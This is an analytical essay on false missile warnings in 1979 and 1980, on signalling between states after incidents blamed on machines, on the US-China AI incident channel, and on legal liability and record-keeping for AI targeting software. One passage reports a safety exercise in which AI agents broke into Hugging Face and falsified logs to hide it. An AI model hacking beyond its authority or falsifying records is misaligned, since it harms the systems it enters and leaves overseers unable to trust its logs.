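Finding the fault was harder because it came and went. NORAD's staff thought equipment errors of this general kind happened two or three times a year, but they had kept no records of them. They also had no display of what their computers were sending to the other posts. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD briefing paper, records that staff analysed the data recordings on 4 June and installed software to catch a repeat. At about that time, Brzezinski told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident*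 that the Pentagon did not yet know what had triggered the display.

Staff then set up the computers exactly as they had been on 3 June and tried to reproduce the error. It recurred on 6 June. The new software failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. The next day, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that engineers had traced all three incidents to one device. A week later they suspected a 46-cent chip, but the evidence was still incomplete because the chip would not fail again in tests. When Brown reported this in July, Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

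| Warning | Time to reject it | Time to find the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Under 6 minutes | Days to identify the test data; its route into the live system never reproduced |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 to 3 minutes, by Brown's account | 4 days to the device, 11 days to the suspect chip |

A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine less. Brzezinski estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Eleven days is more than 500 times as long as a land-based missile's flight. The officers didn't need to know the cause because they only had to find out whether any missiles were in the air, which they could check directly with satellites and radars.

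### How much the human check proved

Brown credited "human safeguards", and the officers did judge correctly. But they also had much better information than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had no wider air picture to compare with the symbol on their screen. NORAD's satellites and radars measured different physical effects, so a single fault was unlikely to cause false readings in both.

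The officers were also used to alarms that came to nothing. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. This experience protected against over-trust, but Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one, which would be a case of algorithm aversion. The senators also asked whether staff who were busy tracing stray data could have handled a real attack that followed it.

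Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, was less reassured. He thought officers might have launched bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if the two governments had been in a political crisis. This seems right, because a real Soviet test would have shown up on the sensors as well.

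NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and stopped testing its communication lines with messages in the attack format. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. But GAO found in 1985 that NORAD's systems were still reporting false events.

The Soviet Union had false warnings too. In 1983 its computers reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. Keating notes that Petrov took a risk by not alerting his superiors. People who want a human in the loop for nuclear decisions often have someone like Petrov in mind, but his example doesn't show how often other officers would have done the same.

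### The view from Moscow

The Soviet government could not see NORAD's screens or hear its officers' conversations. Five days after the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's leaders about the warning at the time. Officials had told The New York Times that the warning was not urgent enough to pass on to them, apparently to avoid frightening the public. But this alarmed Moscow, because it implied that American forces had reacted to a supposed nuclear attack without their leaders' knowledge.

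Washington took 20 days to reply. It called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, had argued for a more straightforward answer. In an internal State Department memo (1979), he asked whether Americans would not be concerned to learn of a similar Soviet alert in which a dozen planes took off.

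The United States truthfully said that the warning was an accident, but American diplomats gave NATO allies a wrong explanation of why the fighters had taken off. After the 1980 alarms, Brown told Carter that the Pentagon should be "brutally honest internally" but repair the system "with a minimum of publicity". A Soviet analyst who noticed the gaps and contradictions could reasonably have suspected that the Americans were hiding something worse.

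### "The machine did it"

The other state's problem is harder when somebody has died than it was in 1979 and 1980, when nobody fired. In a hypothetical case, an armed drone boat from country A fires on a patrol ship from country B and kills two sailors. A says that the boat's software mistook the ship for a target. B has to decide among four explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Why B might still doubt it |
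|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The boat makes the same mistake in tests | A runs the tests, and a real fault may not recur |
| Operator error | A recording of the mistaken command | A could blame a junior sailor for carrying out a secret order |
| Interference by a third party | Traces of hacking or jamming | A could plant traces, and a skilled hacker could erase them |
| Deliberate attack | An order to fire, or other forces moving into position | Orders are secret, and forces also move to defend themselves after an accident |

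B cannot settle the matter by asking A, because a country that attacked on purpose also has a reason to blame the software, which is to avoid retaliation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and that A would blame the software 95% of the time after an accident and 80% of the time after an attack. If A blames the software, B should raise its estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to about 54%.

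B would learn more from an action that an attacker would be reluctant to take. If A recalls all its armed boats to port and lets B inspect one, B might judge that A would do this after 70% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. B's estimate of the probability of an accident would then rise from 50% to about 88%. The recall also makes B safer whatever the cause, because the boats cannot fire again.

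An honest government may also be unable to prove its case. NORAD could not have reproduced the 1979 fault if Brezhnev had demanded a demonstration, and in July 1980 it could not make the chip fail. Faults in AI software can be even harder to reproduce, because some systems give different outputs for the same input. Lawfare points out that lying about planned wrongdoing becomes easier when the technology leaves little evidence of it.

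A could hand over the boat's logs, but they might reveal the range of its sensors, what they fail to recognise and how it decides to fire. B could use that information to defeat every other boat of the same type. A full set of NORAD's records of the June 1980 alarms would have shown Soviet planners how quickly SAC's crews reacted and that NORAD could not see its own outgoing messages. A could release only part of the logs, but B would then have to trust A's choice of what to remove. The Senate made a partial disclosure of this kind four months after the alarms, when it published an unclassified version of Hart and Goldwater's report that explained the faulty chip but left out many of the exact times.

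The logs might also be false without A knowing. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a safety exercise in which nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. A government that found such agents in its networks might easily suspect a foreign intelligence service. If it asked the company for the logs, the company could unknowingly send altered ones.

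### Rules for ships, and perhaps for drones

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to reduce such disputes at sea without first agreeing on anyone's motives. American and Soviet warships often manoeuvred dangerously close to each other in the 1960s. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972.

The agreement required ships to stay well clear of each other to avoid collisions and not to manoeuvre in ways that hindered the other side's formations. Surveillance ships also had to keep their distance, according to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016). Each side normally gave three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés in the two capitals, and officials met every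 year to review the agreement, according to FAS. After the first review, the two sides also banned simulated attacks on each other's civilian ships. Eleven more NATO members later signed similar agreements with Moscow.

These rules work partly because both crews can see whether a ship has come too close. A crew can report a breach without proving that the captain intended it. The annual meetings also let officers who already know each other discuss small incidents before a serious one occurs.

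In a 2021 paper for the think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems. Under rules like those of 1972, a drone boat would have to stay a set distance from crewed ships, and its owner would have to give notice of exercises and report incidents. B could then complain that A's boat had come too close before it fired, whether the cause was a bug, a hacker or an order. Governments could also write the rules into the software, and a boat that obeyed them would be less likely to get into a dangerous position.

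The 1972 rules would still be hard to adapt for machines. A captain can break a rule on distance to avoid a third ship and explain this by radio, whereas a drone might follow the rule and collide, or fail to respond to the call. Governments may also take more risks with an uncrewed boat. The agreement would not cover decision-support systems, whose mistakes look to the other side like human acts. A chatbot's error nearly led the United States to board a Chinese ship, for example, and China would have seen an ordinary armed boarding.

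The idea remains a proposal. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the idea was feasible. One participant in the resulting workshop thought that people had spent more hours that day on such measures for uncrewed systems than in all previous years.

### The US-China channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a way to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the idea to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Five days later, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*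 (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue would meet by November.

The Chinese government's announcement was nearly identical to the White House's, but used "AI" instead of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* pointed out that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. Trump said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI, and that they had spent most of that time on his renaming of it.

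Most of what is known about the channel's possible scope comes from outside experts whom VOA interviewed. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson argued that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The governments did not say in their announcements whether the channel covers mistakes by armed forces.

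Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. NORAD's figures show why the threshold matters. In 1979 its sensors prompted 1,544 routine conferences, about four a day, and 78 about possible threats. Hart and Goldwater counted only four conferences in 1979 and 1980 that were serious enough to bring in senior officers. If the United States had reported every routine conference, Moscow would probably have stopped paying attention, but reporting only those four would have given the two sides little practice at handling reports.

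On 10 November Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which he hoped would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi have since met in Shenzhen. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working or that anyone has used it.

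A working hotline would not guarantee that anyone used it in time. By 1979, the two superpowers had had one for years, as well as a secret 1976 protocol on messages about nuclear incidents. Yet in the documents published so far, the first message between the two governments about the November alarm is Brezhnev's complaint. This is a good argument for regular contact of the kind the 1972 agreement created. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise call for Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

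In the first minutes of an incident, an officer calling the other side on a hotline will rarely know the cause. On 3 June 1980, an American caller could not have explained the fault behind the false missile warning, but could have said that satellites and radars showed no attack and that the bombers were staying on the ground. Soviet observers might have been able to check the claim about the bombers. An attacker could also make such a call to gain time, so a promise not to fire again would be more credible if the other side could watch the forces pull back.

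Somebody also has to know that an AI incident is happening. Even if the channel had existed, the officers planning to board the Chinese ship would have had no reason to call Beijing about AI until they learned about the chatbot.

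## Who can be held responsible in law

The state, the operator, the commander or the company that supplied the software could be held responsible, and the law sets a different test for each. Two governments can calm a crisis without agreeing on who was at fault, but the families of the dead usually want someone held responsible.

In an invented strike, an air force's database lists a building as a militia's radio station. The militia left three years ago and a clinic moved in, but nobody updated the entry. The targeting software normally puts a warning beside old entries, and for months it has flagged every old entry the operator knew about. After a faulty update, it doesn't flag this one. Standing rules require the operator to open the latest satellite image, which takes two minutes and would show ambulances outside. But the commander wants the operator to approve 60 targets within an hour.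 The operator approves this one in 20 seconds without opening the image, and a missile kills eleven people.

The strike would not have happened if the entry had been current, if the warning had worked, or if someone had looked at the image. Each failure was therefore a cause of the deaths, and whoever caused one can point to the other two.

### The state

The state is the easiest party to connect to the strike. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a warring state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions repeats the rule. The rule applies even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey orders. Using software does not change this, because a program is not a legal person to whom a government could shift responsibility. In the invented case, the air force chose to use the company's software, and its own personnel fired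 the missile.

This rule attributes the act to the state, but it does not establish that the state broke the law. Forces that hit civilians by mistake may have acted lawfully if they took the required precautions. The 1977 protocol obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual also calls for feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A Patriot crew that may be hit within a minute can check very little, whereas the clinic was a fixed building and the image was available within two minutes. A court could therefore find that the state had broken this duty without learning why the software gave no warning.

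Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the duty to take precautions in light of Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza. They argue that decision-support systems increasingly help to identify, select and nominate targets, and so can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. This challenges a common defence of the systems, that they are mere aids and leave human decisions intact. Dorsey and Bo add that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort oversight. If they are right, an operator's click to approve a target is poor evidence that anybody verified it.

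States must also investigate alleged war crimes by their own forces and prosecute suspects where appropriate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists this duty among the customary rules that bind every state. A credible report of eleven deaths at a clinic should be enough to start an inquiry, whatever the cause. But because the duty concerns crimes, a government could conclude that nobody meant to hit a clinic and end the inquiry without finding the faulty update.

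Victims have great difficulty enforcing these duties in court. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States for negligence by the crew of the Vincennes. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, held in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) that American courts could in principle judge such a case. But it dismissed the claim because the government keeps its immunity for combat in time of war. That immunity applied whether the military had acted "carefully or negligently", so better evidence about the crew or Aegis could not have saved the claim.

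Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

### The operator

To convict a person of a war crime, a prosecutor must normally prove what that person knew and intended. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, examines how this requirement applies to operators who trust a machine too much. He deals mainly with autonomous weapons, but in one of his two scenarios a person approves each target, as in the clinic strike.

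The Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires intent and knowledge unless a provision sets a different standard. For the crime of attacking civilians, the accused must have known that civilians were there and intended them to be the object of the attack. Judges in one ICC case held that knowing a consequence will follow means being close to certain of it. The operator in the clinic case believed the building was a radio station, and so had neither the knowledge nor the intent.

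Lawyers call this a mistake of fact. The mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable, although judges may treat a wildly unreasonable belief as a sign that the accused is lying. The attack must also have been lawful if the belief had been true, so an operator who hit this clinic while aiming at a different clinic would have no defence.

A separate crime covers attacks that cause clearly excessive civilian harm. It is no easier to prove here, because the accused must actually have judged the harm to be excessive, and an operator who expected no civilians would not have made that judgment.

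Courts have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough to convict. A reckless person sees that a harmful result is possible and accepts the risk. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians. An ICRC commentary does too, but it excludes ordinary negligence. The ICC's general rule excludes recklessness, though some ICC judges have treated the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent. The UN mission that investigated Minab based its finding on recklessness, so its conclusion might not support a conviction under the ICC's stricter rule. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the ICC.

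Even the recklessness standard may not cover the operator in the clinic case. After months of reliable warnings, the operator may never have considered that a warning could fail to appear. Coco points out that a person who does not see a risk because of automation bias has not knowingly accepted it. Perversely, operators become harder to convict the more completely they trust the software.

An operator who opened the image, saw the ambulances and approved the strike anyway would be at greater legal risk. Jovchevski and colleagues associate never looking with negligence, which is not enough for most war crimes. Coco also discusses a proposal to treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge when somebody suspects the truth and avoids confirming it. No ICC ruling has adopted this proposal, and even under it the operator might lack the intent to attack civilians.

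National law can go further and punish negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. A jury could reasonably decide either way about the operator in the clinic case, who broke a rule. Opening all 60 images would have taken two hours and the commander had allowed one, but the operator had time to open nearly 30 and did not open the clinic's.

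Disciplinary charges are simpler. US military law, for example, punishes service members who neglect duties they knew or should have known about. A court martial could convict the operator for skipping the image without deciding whether anyone had committed a war crime.

### The commander

A commander who orders an attack on a building they know to be a clinic is directly guilty. The doctrine of command responsibility covers commanders who gave no such order. Under the ICC Statute, military commanders are responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It is much easier to prove that a commander should have known about a crime than that they intended it, so the doctrine seems well suited to a commander who let staff trust the software too much.

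Command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If the operator's honest mistake rules out a crime, the commander is not liable under this doctrine. The software cannot count as the subordinate either, because on the usual view a subordinate must be human. Coco describes a minority argument by Buchan and Tsagourias that a "crime" could mean any prohibited act, whether or not anyone was culpable, but he finds no support for it in case law.

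Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". They would count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, along with officers in the field. They would also hold people liable as accessories if they knowingly relied on AI in ways that made unlawful results more likely. They prefer this to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The accessory proposal is more convincing because it depends on what the accused knew. Calling a programmer a commander greatly broadens the term, since a programmer cannot discipline soldiers and may not know where they are using the software.

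In *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, Cho (2026) proposes that courts presume recklessness when a commander authorises a high-risk decision-support system or fails to prevent its use. Commanders could escape liability by showing that they had taken proper care. This would help with the main practical problem, that the armed forces hold the evidence. But the ICC Statute gives defendants the right not to have the burden of proof reversed, so the court's member states would probably have to amend the Statute before judges could adopt Cho's presumption.

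Commanders often know more than operators about how frequently a system fails. If software is right about 99% of targets and its errors are independent, an operator approving one target has good reason to think it is military, but a commander approving 500 can be more than 99% sure that at least one is not (1 − 0.99^500). The commander still does not know which one, and a prosecutor normally has to prove a crime attack by attack. The Israeli officers who said that their army treated mistakes statistically were describing this kind of knowledge, which fits recklessness much better than intent.

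The commander in the clinic case is most open to blame for the pace of the work. Allowing an hour for 60 targets made it impossible to follow the rule on images, and the duty to verify targets falls on those who plan or decide on an attack. Jovchevski and colleagues reason similarly about Lavender. They attribute deaths to "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system when those deaths resulted from a lack of time to verify targets. Yet failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under the ICC Statute, so the commander is more likely to face a reprimand or dismissal than a war-crimes trial.

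### The supplier

Louis Mosley, Palantir's head in the UK and Europe, told the BBC in an interview carried by MyJoyOnline that responsibility for how people use Maven's output must remain "with the military organisation". Palantir has also denied responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike.

A contract can settle such questions between a company and its customer. If the contract for the invented software required a warning beside every old entry, the government could claim damages for the faulty update. If it required the company only to display the government's data, the company could reply that it had delivered what it sold. The clinic's patients never signed the contract, so it cannot take away their rights, but it is evidence of what the software was supposed to do.

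American companies have a further protection, the government-contractor defence. The Supreme Court established it in 1988 in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a case about a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The court ruled that a manufacturer is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the dangers involved.

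The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), refused to widen this defence. A Taliban operative working for Fluor, a contractor at an American base in Afghanistan, had built a bomb there and injured a soldier, Winston Hencely. The Army blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's poor supervision. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from combat operations. The Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three, reasoning that the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained of. The court also repeated that the defence does not generally cover a stock product, or a defect that the government's specifications did not address.

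By that reasoning, the software company would be protected if the air force had specified exactly which entries should carry a warning and the company had told it about the danger. The company would probably not be protected if an update accidentally broke the warnings.

This helps an injured American soldier more than it helps the clinic's patients. In the Vincennes case, the Ninth Circuit also dismissed claims that the makers of Aegis had designed it badly, holding that contractors owe no duty of reasonable care to people against whom the American military directs authorised force. *Hencely* weakens part of that reasoning, since a hidden design flaw is hardly the military's choice. But Hencely was an American soldier on an American base, and his case did not settle what a contractor owes to foreigners whom its product helps to kill.

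Congress could settle whether military contractors can be sued for negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists options that include a law shielding contractors from such suits and one shielding only those who followed specific government orders. Five days after the Supreme Court's ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence companies were likely to reconsider their pricing and approach to risk. They might, for example, ask for indemnities, under which the government promises to cover any damages. Victims could then collect from public funds, but a company with an indemnity has less to lose from a careless update.

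Lawsuits can also bring out facts, because each side can demand documents from the other. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, warned that Fluor might seek sensitive documents and question commanders about wartime decisions. The chance to obtain such evidence gives families waiting on an unpublished military inquiry a reason to sue, though a government can ask judges to keep secret material out of a case.

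### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that if a machine changes its own behaviour in use, nobody may have enough control over it to deserve the blame.

Another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. The programmer may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, the commander cannot control its choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

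Critics reply that people choose to accept the unpredictability. Those who design, test, deploy or authorise a system can know that it will sometimes fail, and can limit where it operates or refuse to use it. The ICRC likewise holds that, in law, responsibility for judging whether a target is lawful rests with individuals and their commanders and cannot pass to a computer program. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that commanders and analysts must answer for errors even when nobody explicitly decided to strike.

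Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, also reject the idea that humans can no longer control the technology. They blame incentives and political pressure for making human oversight nominal. Their account of Minab is unreliable, because they call it increasingly certain that Claude identified the school as a target and later reporting does not support this. Their general argument does not depend on that account.

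The critics have the stronger argument about the clinic, because nothing in that case depended on a machine having learned something that nobody could foresee. Sparrow was also writing about weapons that choose their own targets, whereas here a person approved the strike.

But a person can be answerable in principle without being guilty in court. The person who neglected the database, the operator who trusted the software, the commander who hurried everyone, and the company that released a bad update may each deserve some blame but not meet the test for a war crime. This gap arises because criminal law requires a mental element and because many people are involved, so it would exist even without AI.

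### The moral crumple zone

Coco suggests that lawmakers consider closing the gap with offences based on negligence, or even strict liability, with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes. The risk is that prosecutors would use such offences mainly against operators. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although an indicator light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

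The clinic's operator is easy to blame in this way because the approval carries the operator's name. Whoever neglected the database or wrote the update may not appear in the file. Coco hopes that a negligence offence would make operators more careful, and cites early studies in which accountability reduced automation bias, but acknowledges that the evidence is disputed. Accountability made no significant difference to the pilots in Mosier's simulator. An offence that applied to those who set an impossible workload would be fairer and give commanders a reason to allow time for checks.

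The military cases only partly support Elish. Early reports blamed the Tornado's dead crew, and an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director after the loss of the F/A-18. But the Gettysburg inquiry put most of the blame on the captain, and after the Tornado and Vincennes shootdowns nobody at any level received formal punishment.

### What can be enforced without knowing the cause

Suppose that investigators never find out why the warning failed to appear. Several duties would still apply.

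| Duty or claim | What somebody must show | Is the software fault needed? |
|---|---|---|
| State's responsibility for the act | Its forces fired the missile | No |
| State's duty to verify the target | It omitted a feasible check | No |
| State's duty to investigate | There is a credible allegation of a war crime | No |
| Discipline of the operator | The rules required a look at the image, and the operator did not open it | No |
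| War-crimes charge against the operator or commander | What that person knew and intended | Only what the person saw or knew of it |
| Government's contract claim | The software did not do what the company had promised | Yes, though not always its origin |
| Victims' claim against the supplier | A defect in the software helped to cause the deaths | Yes |

A war-crimes prosecutor would need to know whether the operator's screen showed a warning, but would not need to find the software bug. An operator who dismissed a warning knew of a risk, which may not be true if none appeared. Victims suing the supplier would need technical records that only the company and the military are likely to hold.

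The duties that are easiest to prove fall mostly on the state, which foreign victims can rarely take to court. A suit against a company avoids the state's immunity, but it depends on evidence that victims are least able to get. A government can spare them both problems by paying compensation voluntarily. The United States was able to do so for Flight 655 while still disputing who was at fault.

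## What should be recorded, and who should review it

A prosecutor, a disciplinary board and a lawyer suing the supplier would all want to know what was on the operator's screen before the hypothetical strike on the clinic, and which files the operator opened. No published American rule clearly requires the armed forces to record this for software like Maven. Some existing rules come close to requiring it, and researchers and members of Congress have proposed others.

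### What the rules require

| Text | What it requires | Does it cover software like Maven? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's "traceable" principle (2020) | Staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation | Yes | Not cancelled |
| The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Staff can audit a weapon's technology and data sources, and the Pentagon collects data after the weapon enters service | Not on the usual reading | In force, with a new version ordered |
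| JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI (2024) | Teams assess and document a project's risks, and each defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI | Yes, in British forces | In force |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | States let their own defence staff audit how they develop AI, and train users to reduce automation bias | Yes | Voluntary |
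| Draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons (May 2025) | States take measures to detect, correct or reduce automation bias | No | Still a draft |

The two American texts mainly concern how engineers design and document a system. A contractor could satisfy them with complete design papers and test results, but an investigator would still not know what one analyst saw on the night of the al-Qaim strike. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the full text of Directive 3000.09, requires technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023) pointed out that this clause was new and connected it with deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain. The directive also requires the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to set standards for collecting data on weapons in service, to find out whether later changes have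 made them less safe. It does not require a record of who approved a target and on what evidence.

The directive's exclusion of decision-support systems is becoming harder to defend. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapon systems to include those that identify possible targets, rank them and bring them to an operator's attention, all of which Maven does. As more of the steps between the platform and the weapon become automatic, whether the directive applies will depend on where the Pentagon's lawyers decide the "weapon system" begins.

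JSP 936 covers AI throughout British defence and sends the riskiest projects to senior officials or ministers for approval, so an investigator would at least know which officer to ask. But the document is mainly a set of rules for managing projects rather than a specification for a targeting log.

The international texts are weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration by October 2024, but the declaration is not binding and gives outsiders no right to see anything. The UN draft may imply some logging, because a state could hardly detect automation bias without recording how people respond to a machine's advice. But the UN talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so an army whose officers approve each target could say the text does not apply to it.

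On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be binding. The agreement does not require any army to record more than it already does.

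### After the Pentagon's January strategy

In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. That strategy does not appear to have cancelled the 2020 principles or Directive 3000.09. In June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive, which suggests it was still in force. In October, congressional auditors were still checking whether projects followed the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI.

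Those guidelines are in a 2021 memo that grew out of the 2020 principles. The auditors, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, if a project's own officials don't know whether anyone will monitor the system, they probably don't have a good plan for logging what it does.

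Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the memo is "not a department instruction". The division that helps staff apply it had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It also ordered, by the same deadline, a policy on the use of AI in national security systems that includes reporting requirements. It cancelled a 2024 Biden administration memorandum and its associated guidance. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a rapid update shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force.

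The 90 days ended on 3 September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and neither the new directive nor the reporting policy appears to have been published since. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", but its public text doesn't order anyone to carry it out. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may include such an order.

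The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. To comply, an agency has to know which version it is running, and this information could help investigators. In the clinic case, it would have led them to the faulty update.

Changes in targeting doctrine may make a log of approvals less useful. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports that the Pentagon revised its doctrine in April without publishing it. The new version describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Nobody would approve each action in such a system, so the log would have to record who was monitoring, what they could see and how long they had to intervene.

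Since 8 September, the Pentagon has required teams that use AI to write software to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. No public rule requires records this detailed for intelligence reports.

### Flight recorders

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. The box would continuously record what the robot's sensors detected, the commands sent to its motors and its main decisions, all with timestamps, and if possible the reasons for those decisions.

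Continuous recording helps investigators identify omission errors. A log with one entry for each recommendation has no entry for a drone that the software never marked. A continuous recorder would keep the radar data, so investigators could see that the drone was visible and that no alert appeared, but recording everything uses far more storage. A sensible compromise would be to overwrite raw data after a few weeks unless somebody reports an incident, and to keep the entries on recommendations for years. Investigators would still lack the raw data for any incident discovered after it was overwritten.

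Winfield and Jirotka also argued that a recorder is of little use without a process for investigating accidents. Civil aviation has such a process, and under international rules its investigators look for causes in order to prevent accidents and do not assign blame. They should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. If they miss the one-year target, they must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Armies have resisted outside scrutiny of this kind, partly because a military accident report, unlike an airline's, could help an enemy.

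### Proposals for decision support

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. Under their proposal, one named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, and people would carefully review the target at every stage of the targeting cycle. The Pentagon would keep logs and any reasoning the model wrote out, and lawyers would review the software as they review a new weapon.

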